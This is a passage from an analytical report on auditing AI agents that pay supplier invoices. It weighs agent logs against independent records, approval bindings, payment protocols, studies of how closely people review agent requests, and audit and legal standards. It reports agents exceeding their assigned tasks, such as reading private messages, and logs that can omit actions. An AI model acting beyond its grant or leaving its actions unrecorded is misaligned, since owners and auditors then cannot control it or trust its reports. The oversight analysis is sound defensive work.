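where ⊥ means undecidable. If the log never identifies suppliers, it cannot show whether the agent kept to the approved list, whether it holds ten payments or ten million. The authors say that this is "not a deep result", but it gives auditors a cheap first test, because they can compare the policy with the log's list of fields before reading any entries. They should do so one rule at a time. A payment of 11,000 euros breaks the amount limit even if nobody can tell who received it.

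The framework grades integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log could reach the top level and still omit payments, because the framework measures coverage separately, as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. To calculate that share, an auditor must know how many relevant actions there were, which the agent's log cannot show. The auditor therefore needs an outside record, even though the integrity scale does not require one.

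Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. In the first, a scanner found 617 security problems in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. Nian and colleagues reason that code with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scanner did not test whether any log was wrong.

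The second set concerns the burden of checking and recording each tool call before it runs. A program called Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about 20 seconds in total for 2,450 payments a month. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the company would have to sort out about 29 legitimate payments a month, which would take far more time than the delay. Aegis records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

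The third set covers what auditors can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical pattern in the words each agent writes, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 21% to 25% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method might help auditors trace a misleading report to one agent, but it cannot reveal an unlogged payment or show that anyone approved it.

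The authors built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not shown a complete audit of one deployed system using all five dimensions. Of these results, the delay is the most useful for the dispute about logs because it weakens the argument that recording every action in advance is too slow. Whether such a record counts as independent depends on who controls the program that writes it.

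### Separate records with a shared identifier

An IETF draft of September 2026 describes how several parties could record the same task. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep records of their own part. It is an individual draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it, and its field names are placeholders. For the invoice agent, the records would fit together like this:

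1. The head of accounts payable approves a grant. Her system records the approval, and another record shows how the agent's permissions changed.
2. The invoice agent passes a payment to its sub-agent and records the delegation, including its scope and expiry time.
3. The sub-agent sends the payment instruction. The request carries an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to it.
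4. The bank records the request as it arrived, with the same identifier.
5. An audit store that is separate from the agent collects the records, and an auditor uses the identifier to line them up.

The auditor could replay the permission changes in sequence to work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:04. Delegation claims in the tokens would help connect the agent to the person it acted for.

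Companies could also register important records with a transparency log, an append-only list that issues a receipt for each entry. Once a record has a receipt, nobody can deny that it existed or change its content unnoticed. The draft makes registration optional, along with attestation, which is evidence of what software was running when a record was produced.

The draft's text is less strict about independence than its diagram. It says that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but it also lets an agent's own host computer do the recording if the company registers the records with a transparency service. These safeguards are not equivalent, because a transparency log will not contain a record of a payment that the host never submitted. The draft also lets each agent run its own audit store, although Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that this requires more trust in the agent's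 operator.

A shared identifier also helps only with actions that carry it. Searching by the task's identifier would miss a payment made with an old bank password, so the auditor still has to start from the bank's full list. Figuera similarly recommends that the owner of signed receipts download the whole receipt log and search it locally instead of relying on the log's operator to return every match. This takes a lot of resources, so an alternative is to send each receipt to several independent logs.

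The draft does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who collude across all the roles.

### Privacy, storage and who keeps the second record

Separate records expose sensitive information to more parties. A prompt to the invoice agent might include a supplier's bank details or an employee's medical expenses. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets others link a person's activity across services. Even an entry that contains only a hash reveals when something happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing the content elsewhere and registering its hash, encrypting identifiers so that only the auditor can read them, or using a different identifier for each service.

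Each of these makes the audit harder. If the second record holds only the hash of a payment instruction, the auditor can confirm that a copy is genuine but must still get the copy from someone, perhaps the team under audit. If that team has lost it, the auditor cannot recover the amount from the hash. Zhao proposes a more practical approach of keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict and limiting who can see them and for how long. For the invoice agent, these fields might be the supplier, amount, time, agent and grant, without the text of the invoice.

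Storage appears to be a smaller problem. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the data that Dai and colleagues needed for their comparison was 1.08 times the size of the harnesses' logs. Their actual ledger was 2.78 times the size of the logs, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept every version. The runs were short, and an agent that works for weeks would produce more data, but these ratios suggest that most companies could afford to store it. Routing the model's traffic through the recorder added about a millisecond per call.

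The harder decision is who should keep the second record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator controls a tamper-evident log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. The model's provider is one outside party that could keep the record. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. But when the team later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A provider's copy also records only what the model asked for, so it can't show what the bank did.

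*HANSARD* would place recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegations. This would cover sub-agents better than a ledger of model traffic, but someone would have to run all five. The invoice agent needs fewer recorders, since the bank already records the payments and the authorization server records the grants.

Zhao suggests that guidance should ask each company to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The company also needs to make someone responsible for investigating each mismatch and deciding whether it reflects a late bank entry, a fault in the log or an unauthorised payment.

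## Does a recorded approval show that the owner authorised the action?

Suppose the bank statement and the agent log both show that the invoice agent paid a supplier 9,400 euros on 12 March. The company also has an entry that reads "approved, head of accounts payable, 10:04". An auditor still has to find out what she approved, because "approved" can mean four things.

| What "approved" may mean | Evidence that can show it | What remains open |
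|---|---|---|
| Someone clicked "approve" in the agent's interface | The interface's log | Who clicked, and whether a grant followed |
| The authorization server recorded a grant | The server's log, with her sign-in | Whether the grant covered this payment |
| She approved this exact payment | An approval that contains the payee, account, amount and time limit, matched to the bank's record | Whether she read it |
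| She made an informed decision | Only indirect evidence, such as what the screen showed and what she has refused before | What she understood |

A click is the weakest evidence. In Zhao's email case, a logged confirmation did not make up for a missing grant.

A recorded approval may not reflect a click, because many coding agents let users approve everything in advance. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do this in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber puts the share for experienced users at over 40%. If a log marks every action in such a session "approved", an auditor needs to know whether a person approved each one or a setting did so automatically.

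Records can't establish that a decision was informed, because they show what a system displayed and what a person did, but not what she understood. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. A perfect record would show that the user approved that exact command, even though she didn't know what it did.

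### Binding an approval to one payment

A company can get good evidence that someone approved an exact payment by using a digest, the short code that a hash function produces. The software writes the payment's details in a fixed format, computes the digest, shows the details to the head of accounts payable and records her approval of that digest. Just before the money leaves, a separate system computes the digest again from the instruction it is about to send. If any detail has changed, the digests differ and the system refuses to pay.

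Suppose the owner approves a payment to Adler, a supplier, at 10:04. At 10:15 a fraudster posing as Adler emails new bank details, and a purchasing clerk enters them in the supplier list. At 10:20 the agent takes the new account number from the list and sends the payment instruction. The digests in this example are invented.

| | Approved at 10:04 | Instruction at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Adler | Adler |
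| Account | ending 4471 | ending 8826 |
| Amount | 9,400.00 euros | 9,400.00 euros |
| Valid until | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Digest | 5c1e | b90a |

A log entry that read "9,400 euros to Adler, approved" would match both columns, but the digests differ, so the system stops the payment and asks her to approve the new details. If she also believes the fraudster's email and approves them, every later check will pass.

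The method protects only the details that go into the digest. Without the account number in the input, both columns would have produced the same digest. The format also has to be fixed, because "9400" and "9,400.00" give different digests for the same amount. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping requires a standard format for this reason.

Nobody can read a payment's details from its digest, so the owner has to trust the approval screen. If the screen shows a payment to the account ending 4471 but the software computes the digest from a payment to the account ending 8826, her approval covers a payment she never saw. An auditor therefore has to test the screen as well as the digest.

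### ChainIT's authority protocol

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a complete payment control system built around such a digest. The paper reports no tests of the system, and all five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that sells it.

The design starts from a versioned authority record, which sets out who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. In the paper's example, Jane, a finance director, may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. The record also lets her delegate a much smaller power to a purchasing agent. The agent may pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and may not delegate further.

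A separate entry records Jane's grant to the agent and the version of the authority record under which she made it. An auditor can use this entry to check whether Jane had the authority she gave the agent, which an ordinary token does not show. Later changes create new entries and leave the old ones in place, so the auditor can also see what the agent was allowed to do on any past date.

For a routine invoice of $3,800, the system works as follows:

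1. The agent proposes the payment, and the software computes its digest.
2. A rules engine checks the proposal against the current authority record, the agent's grant and other evidence, such as sanctions checks.
3. The system reserves $3,800 of the agent's monthly limit.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this digest only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The component that connects to the bank recomputes the digest from the actual instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.
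6. The system records the outcome and seals the evidence.

Ten conditions must all hold at the moment of execution, including a valid authority record, a recent check for revocation, a reservation, any required approvals, a matching digest and an unused credential. A grant that was valid when the agent started work is therefore not enough. High-risk payments need a live revocation check, but lower-risk payments may rely on a saved status up to a set age, so one could still go through shortly after Jane withdrew the grant.

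The agent can pay on its own while it stays within its grant. For a new supplier, a changed account or a larger amount, a person with the authority to make the payment must approve the exact digest. As Blackburn and colleagues put it, "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority." If the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, Jane and a second approver can approve it, but the agent's own limit remains $5,000.

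Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect when an authorised person has been deceived or when approvers collude. It would detect an account number that changed after approval, but not one that was fraudulent from the start. It also depends on accurate outside data and on the security of ChainIT's infrastructure, which issues the credentials and keeps the evidence. Like any gateway, it cannot control a payment that an agent makes by another route.

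### Two payments at once

In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, two $4,000 proposals arrive together when the agent has only $5,000 of its monthly limit left. For agents that share a limit, Zhou and Zhang describe reserving part of it as the remedy.

| Step | Without a reservation | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment A's check finds $5,000 left | Payment A reserves $4,000, which leaves $1,000 |
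| 2 | Payment B's check also finds $5,000 left | Payment B requests $4,000, and the system refuses |
| 3 | Both go through, for a total of $8,000 | Only A goes through, for a total of $4,000 |

Without a reservation, the agent overspends by $3,000 although each payment passed its check.

### Google's signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for agents that shop on a user's behalf. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates contain a hash of it, so nobody can use them for a different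 purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases made with the user present and purchases made in her absence. If she is present, she sees the final basket and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. This is evidence that she approved the exact purchase. If she is absent, she approves an "open" mandate in advance, which names the agent's public key and sets limits, such as permitted merchants, a range of amounts and a total budget. The agent later chooses a basket and signs the final mandates itself, and the companies that receive them check the purchase against her limits. These mandates are evidence that she authorised the agent to buy within those limits and that the purchase met them, but she never approved the purchase itself.

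The budget rule may not prevent overspending when payments overlap. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the checker to add the new amount to what the agent has already spent, compare the result with the maximum, and update the total after approval. It doesn't describe a step for reserving the amount. A company that followed the text but handled two requests at once could approve both even if together they exceed the maximum, as in the $8,000 example.

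Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that an earlier version of AP2 did not require recipients to reject a mandate that had already been used. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added protections against reuse.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude that a valid signature does not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated the information that shaped the purchase before she signed. The signature may also not be the user's, because AP2 accepts signatures from trusted companies that provide agents. An auditor would then be relying on the provider's claim that she consented.

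AP2 would also need additions before a company could use it for supplier invoices. The payment mandate identifies the payee by name, identifier and website but has no field for the payee's bank account, so it would reveal the change to Adler's account only if the basket that Adler signed included the account number. It also has no field for the user's authority within a company, so the auditor would still need the authority matrix.

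### "Proof-carrying" action certificates

A large company may run agents on several platforms that log approvals in different ways. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common certificate for each action across platforms. The software builds the certificate at five checkpoints, where it checks whether the action is allowed, opens a record, notes what the agent's software was assuming, waits for approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome. The name comes from a technique in which a program carries a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Wang's "proof" is a bundle of records that a reviewer can replay, so it is not a mathematical proof that the owner authorised the action.

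The most useful part for an auditor is a label that records whether the approval could have stopped the action:

- **Gate before execution:** the system could hold the action until someone decided.
- **Delegated control:** other software enforced the decision, and the certificate keeps a record of it.
- **Runtime-controlled:** the agent's platform ran the action without a firm review step beforehand.
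- **Observe only:** the evidence arrived after the action had run or the agent had stopped.

For example, a company might import approvals into its records every night. If the invoice agent pays at noon and the approval appears at midnight, the label should be "observe only", because nobody could have used that step to prevent the payment.

Wang tested the design on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four types of platform. In all 96 cases it chose correctly whether to allow the action, simulate it first, send it for approval or block it, while a set of fixed rules was right in 58%. Wang built both the system and the test and has not published the scenarios, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software applies its designer's categories. The design scored only 0.516 for the completeness of its records, where 1 means that every expected record of the steps around a tool call was present.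 Wang attributes this to platforms that supply evidence only after the event.

In Wang's design, an approval record lists the person, the decision, the workflow, the time and the source, but not the payee or the amount. An auditor would have to check separately that the approver had the authority to make the payment and that nobody could change it between approval and execution.

### How carefully people read requests

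Most of the evidence on how people handle agents' requests comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code; the company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

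A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful reader would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse.

In one such test, described by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the classifier is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it has made automatic review the default for many customers. A finance manager might also recognise a wrong invoice more easily than a developer recognises a dangerous command.

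*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group wrote standing rules in advance.

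People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. They spent an average of 142 seconds reviewing all 18 actions, about eight seconds each. Some may have thought the extra actions were helpful, since 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let the agent read their bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they pay limited attention to approval requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual attention may be lower. However,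 76.6% said they checked risky requests (to write, delete or gain higher privileges) more carefully.

None of these studies isolates automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% looks more like fatigue, because a constant bias would have affected the first prompts as much as the later ones. Fatigue is less likely to explain Yan's results, since the session had only 18 actions, but the participants may have misunderstood the task or liked the agent's suggestions.

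### Approving each action or a bounded batch

Supporters of approving each action point out that it lets a person judge the facts of the case, which a rule written a month earlier may not fit. Supporters of batch approval reply that nobody can properly read thousands of requests. Blackburn and colleagues argue that requiring a person to confirm every agent transaction "would make the delegation meaningless", but they accept a batch approval only if it is bound to each individual payment. A list of 60 specific invoices could therefore count, but "this week's invoices" would not.

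Yan's study appears to favour approving each action. The people who wrote standing rules blocked 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned some later participants to the standing-rules group instead of randomising them, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

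However, most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Participants could set each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests that these rules referred to them. Firm rules ("allow" or "never") applied to the other 46 excessive requests and blocked 31. People who choose firm rules may be more cautious, so this does not prove that firm rules work better. But the study shows that a standing rule adds little protection if it only returns the decision to the same person.

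Yan's categories also contained no amounts or payees, so the result is weak evidence about a list of 60 specific invoices. One finding in Hyrax favours larger units of approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Users may think harder about a whole plan, although plans may also need more correction.

For the invoice agent, the best arrangement is probably for software to enforce firm limits and refer only exceptions, such as a new supplier or a changed account, to a person. If 2% of its 2,450 monthly payments were exceptions, the head of accounts payable would have 49 requests to read, and the other 2,401 payments would be authorised through her approval of the limits.

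### An owner of hundreds of agents

Suppose the register names her as the owner of 300 agents. Spending one hour on each per quarter would take 300 hours, more than half her working time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25 hours, which is feasible but allows little more than a glance at a summary. One developer told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." None of these studies covers people who own hundreds of agents, so they do not show where the practical limit lies.

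She could still be a real owner if she has deputies and good monitoring and acts on what they report. Oversight can also take place during or after the action. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents at work, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. But somebody has to do this work, and it should leave traces in the records.

Refusals are one sign that an owner reviews the agent's requests. An owner who approved all 5,000 requests, including several that plainly broke the policy, was not reviewing them. If the agent made no bad requests, though, approving all of them doesn't show that she failed to review them. The company could check by occasionally sending her test requests with wrong account numbers and counting how many she refuses.

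Changes and revocations are better evidence that the owner controls the agents. She might have lowered a limit after a duplicate payment, or withdrawn a grant when a project ended. The auditor can check whether the systems applied each decision and whether she gave a reason at the time. A deputy using her login would create the same records, so the auditor should also ask her about a few of the decisions.

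Time spent on the approval page is better evidence that the owner did not review an action than that she did. If she approved 60 separate invoices in 90 seconds, she almost certainly did not read them. If the page was open for two hours, she may have read every line or been away from her desk. The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems raises the same problem, because a company can name an overseer without giving that person time to do the job.

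## Do existing standards and laws say how much evidence is enough?

Auditors tested whether employees had authority to spend company money long before AI agents existed. One view is that their standards already cover agents, because a payment needs proper approval whether a clerk or an agent prepares it. The opposing view is that the standards leave too much to judgment, and that new rules should specify which records a company must keep for agents.

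Zhao partly agrees with both sides. Zhao's method adapts existing assurance standards, but Zhao also finds that the recent drafts on logging, documentation, evaluation and agent authorization do not specify which records would be enough to show whether a particular claim is true.

### How audit standards rank evidence

AS 1105, the PCAOB's evidence standard, applies to firms that audit US public companies. It sets no fixed amount of evidence, but auditors need more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. More evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". If an auditor has reason to doubt the invoice agent's log, reading all 2,450 entries for March will not remove the doubt.

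AS 1105 ranks sources much as the IIA's Standards do. It favors outside sources, evidence the auditor obtains directly, and records kept under effective controls. ISA 500, the international counterpart, is similar.

AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, also ranks the ways of testing a control. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | For the invoice agent | Limit |
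|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of accounts payable whether she approves every grant | Never enough by itself to conclude that a control works |
| Observation | Watch her review a request | Covers only that moment, and she may take more care while someone watches |
| Inspection | Read the grant log for evidence of her authorization | Only as reliable as the log's source |
| Reperformance | Repeat the payment system's check of each payment against the grants | Depends on complete lists of payments and grants |

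People who think the present standards are adequate can point to several rules that fit agents well. Information from the company must be precise and detailed enough for the audit's purpose, so an auditor could already reject an entry that reads only "payment approved". Auditors may test every item when software can do the work. If they test only the 20 largest payments, they are not allowed to project the result to the other 2,430. If two sources disagree, for example because the bank statement lists a payment that is missing from the agent log, the auditor has to resolve the difference.

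But AS 1105 does not require the auditor to obtain a second record, because the auditor can rely on company records after testing them or the controls over them. The standard also sets out how auditors should weigh records but not which records companies must create. If nobody recorded the grant in March, the auditor can only report that the record is missing.

Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the company's general IT controls work. This approach suits a fixed rule that blocks payments above 10,000 euros, but not an agent that approves invoices by judging whether they look genuine, because the agent may treat similar invoices differently and its supplier may replace the model. Companies therefore have an audit reason, as well as a security reason, to enforce firm limits in ordinary software.

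Financial auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts. The invoice agent may pay up to 60 million euros a year, so a 9,000-euro payment to an unapproved supplier would rarely affect the audit opinion. A company could therefore have a clean opinion on its accounts and still be wrong when it tells a customer that its agent never exceeds its authority.

Some evidence suggests that auditors need guidance to apply general principles. The PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement to help auditors apply its rule on outside information that they receive through the company. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reports that PCAOB inspectors found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how auditors evaluate third-party evidence and test information from their clients. Those auditors already had a rule to follow, so the finding supports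 clearer guidance at least as much as it supports new rules.

### What a supplier's assurance report proves

Many companies will buy an invoice agent as a service, and the supplier may answer questions about it with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The report covers controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

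A type 2 report can be good evidence that the supplier restricted access to its servers, reviewed changes to its software and protected its logs, which the customer could not easily test itself. The report is weak evidence about delegated authority, because the accountant examined the supplier and the head of accounts payable works for the customer. These reports usually list controls that customers must operate themselves, and approving the agent's limits is normally one of them.

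The customer's auditor should also check:

- whether the report covers the agent, or only an older product from the same supplier
- whether it leaves out the company that provides the AI model, as reports may do with subcontractors
- whether its period matches the claim, since a report to 30 September does not cover a model that the supplier installed in November
- which exceptions the accountant found, and how the supplier responded.

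Even a report without exceptions doesn't establish that every payment had a grant, because the accountant tests controls, usually by sampling. AS 1105 also requires auditors to consider how any restrictions or disclaimers in third-party evidence affect its reliability.

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. An accountant can use it to report on almost any statement, provided there are suitable criteria for judging it and evidence can be obtained. A supplier could therefore commission a report on the statement that its agent made no payments in March outside a customer's recorded grants. The level of assurance matters, because a "limited" engagement involves less work than a "reasonable" one. As with SOC 2, a reader can learn little about what the accountant tested from the ISAE 3000 label alone.

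### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and systems that are part of the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties would probably cover an agent that rejects job applicants but not the invoice agent, because paying supplier invoices is not a listed use.

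The European Union's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A grant of authority might be relevant to one of these purposes, but Article 12 does not mention grants.

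Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* concludes that the Act requires no specific fields. This is true of most high-risk systems, but not of those used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This exception supports those who want the law to specify records, because it shows that legislators can write such a list when they think the stakes justify it, although the system still produces its own log.

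The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. These requirements concern what the system makes possible, so an auditor could confirm that a stop button works without learning whether anyone was monitoring the system.

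The Act comes closest to requiring a named owner in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which says deployers must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Appointing an overseer who has no time to do the job would be hard to reconcile with that duty. However, as with COSO's Principle 3, this authority is over the system, and a manager could hold it without having the power to approve the agent's actions. Article 26 does not require a record of who delegated that power.

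Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a supplier runs the agent, the deployer may not control the logs and should secure access to them by contract. Six months is short for an annual audit. An auditor who arrives in January 2029 to test all of 2028 could find that the company had deleted all logs from before July. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which may justify keeping logs longer. Financial institutions keep the logs under the rules for their sector.

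None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 or 26.

Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market or in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article does not define a significant change. This could matter a great deal for agents, because a company may replace an agent's model or add a tool several times a year.

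The regulation also gives the EU's AI Office new powers over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order an operator to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order could preserve an agent's log during an investigation, but could not recover one the operator had already deleted.

### The logging standards are unfinished

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves out. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing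 the others.

Two documents on logging are in progress. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists its European version as a final draft.

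The 2025 draft, published as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, asks organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. It accepts logs from outside observers as well as from the system, but does not require an independent record. It only recommends timestamps. The most useful requirement for an auditor is that the organisation must document, where applicable, why it chose those events and how the system handles failures, such as running out of space for the log. An auditor could then check whether the invoice agent stops paying when it can no longer record its payments.

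CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was working from its own automatic logs. The reconstruction should let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That would help to identify the agent that acted. But the provider sets the intended purpose, while the owner sets the grant, so an agent could easily exceed its grant while staying within its intended purpose. For example, a product sold for paying invoices is within its intended purpose when it pays 50,000 euros, even if the customer's head of accounts payable set a lower limit.

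The draft's definition of harm creates another gap. It covers injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, but includes damage to property only where that can lead to one of these. A 9,000-euro payment to the wrong supplier would not normally count as harm, so a provider that used this definition to decide which events to log might have no reason to log the supplier's name.

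Auditors should also check what a supplier means by "integrity". The draft defines it as "accuracy and completeness", but engineers who say a hash-chained log has integrity usually mean only that nobody has changed it. A supplier who can show only that a log is unchanged could therefore appear to promise that it is accurate and complete.

### NIST, Singapore and financial supervisors

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, is mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for most companies. Under it, an organisation requires approval before creating accounts, assigns managers to them, gives each account only the access it needs and records what happens. For high-impact systems, it also calls for storing audit records on a physically different system. This protects the records from someone who takes over the original system, but the original system may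 still write them.

In August 2025, NIST proposed using "control overlays" to adapt the catalogue to AI, including agents. In February 2026, it published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization and asked for comments on how to link an agent's actions to a person's authority. A concept paper gives auditors questions to ask but creates no duty. Zhao points out that OWASP, a software security organisation, asks for logs that include the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. This advice is more specific, but it is also voluntary.

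Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, to allocate responsibility among people, and to define when a person must approve an action. Of the government guidance discussed here, it comes closest to describing delegated authority for agents, but it is voluntary.

Financial supervisors mostly rely on general rules about people and technology. The UK's rules for senior managers are binding and unusually relevant. Financial firms must identify the senior managers responsible for parts of the business, and a senior manager who delegates a responsibility must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. An agent is not a person, so the manager cannot satisfy this rule by naming the agent. But the rule does not require a separate owner for each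 agent, and the person who set the invoice agent's limit may be several levels below the senior manager.

In the EU, the technical rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also bind financial firms, which must limit shared accounts, ensure that users can be identified for what they do in a system, protect logs against tampering and detect logging failures. A bank that let its agent use an employee's login would have trouble meeting the requirement to identify users. Detecting logging failures is a step towards completeness, at least on the channels the firm records.

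The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI and match controls to its risk. Such guidelines are not legally binding, but they influence how the authority supervises a firm. The same is true of US banking agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which holds a bank responsible for work it hands to another company. A US bank therefore could not pass responsibility for a wrong payment to the supplier of its agent, but the guidance does not specify how the bank should prove who authorised the payment.

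### Comparison by rule

| Rule | Who must follow it | Owner named | Grant recorded | Log kept | Independent record required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1105 | Auditors of US public companies | No | No, but auditors can test records of authorization | No | No, but it ranks higher |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Competent overseers | No | Yes, for at least six months | No |
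| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, as drafted | Nobody yet | Only reviewers of biometric matches | Not a listed trigger for logging | Events chosen by risk | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Account managers | Approval of accounts | Yes | Separate storage for high-impact systems |
| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Advises clear responsibility | Advises limits and approval points | Advises monitoring | No |
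| UK senior manager rules | UK financial firms | Yes, at senior level | No | No | No |
| DORA technical rules | EU financial firms | Identifiable users | Procedures for granting access | Yes | No |

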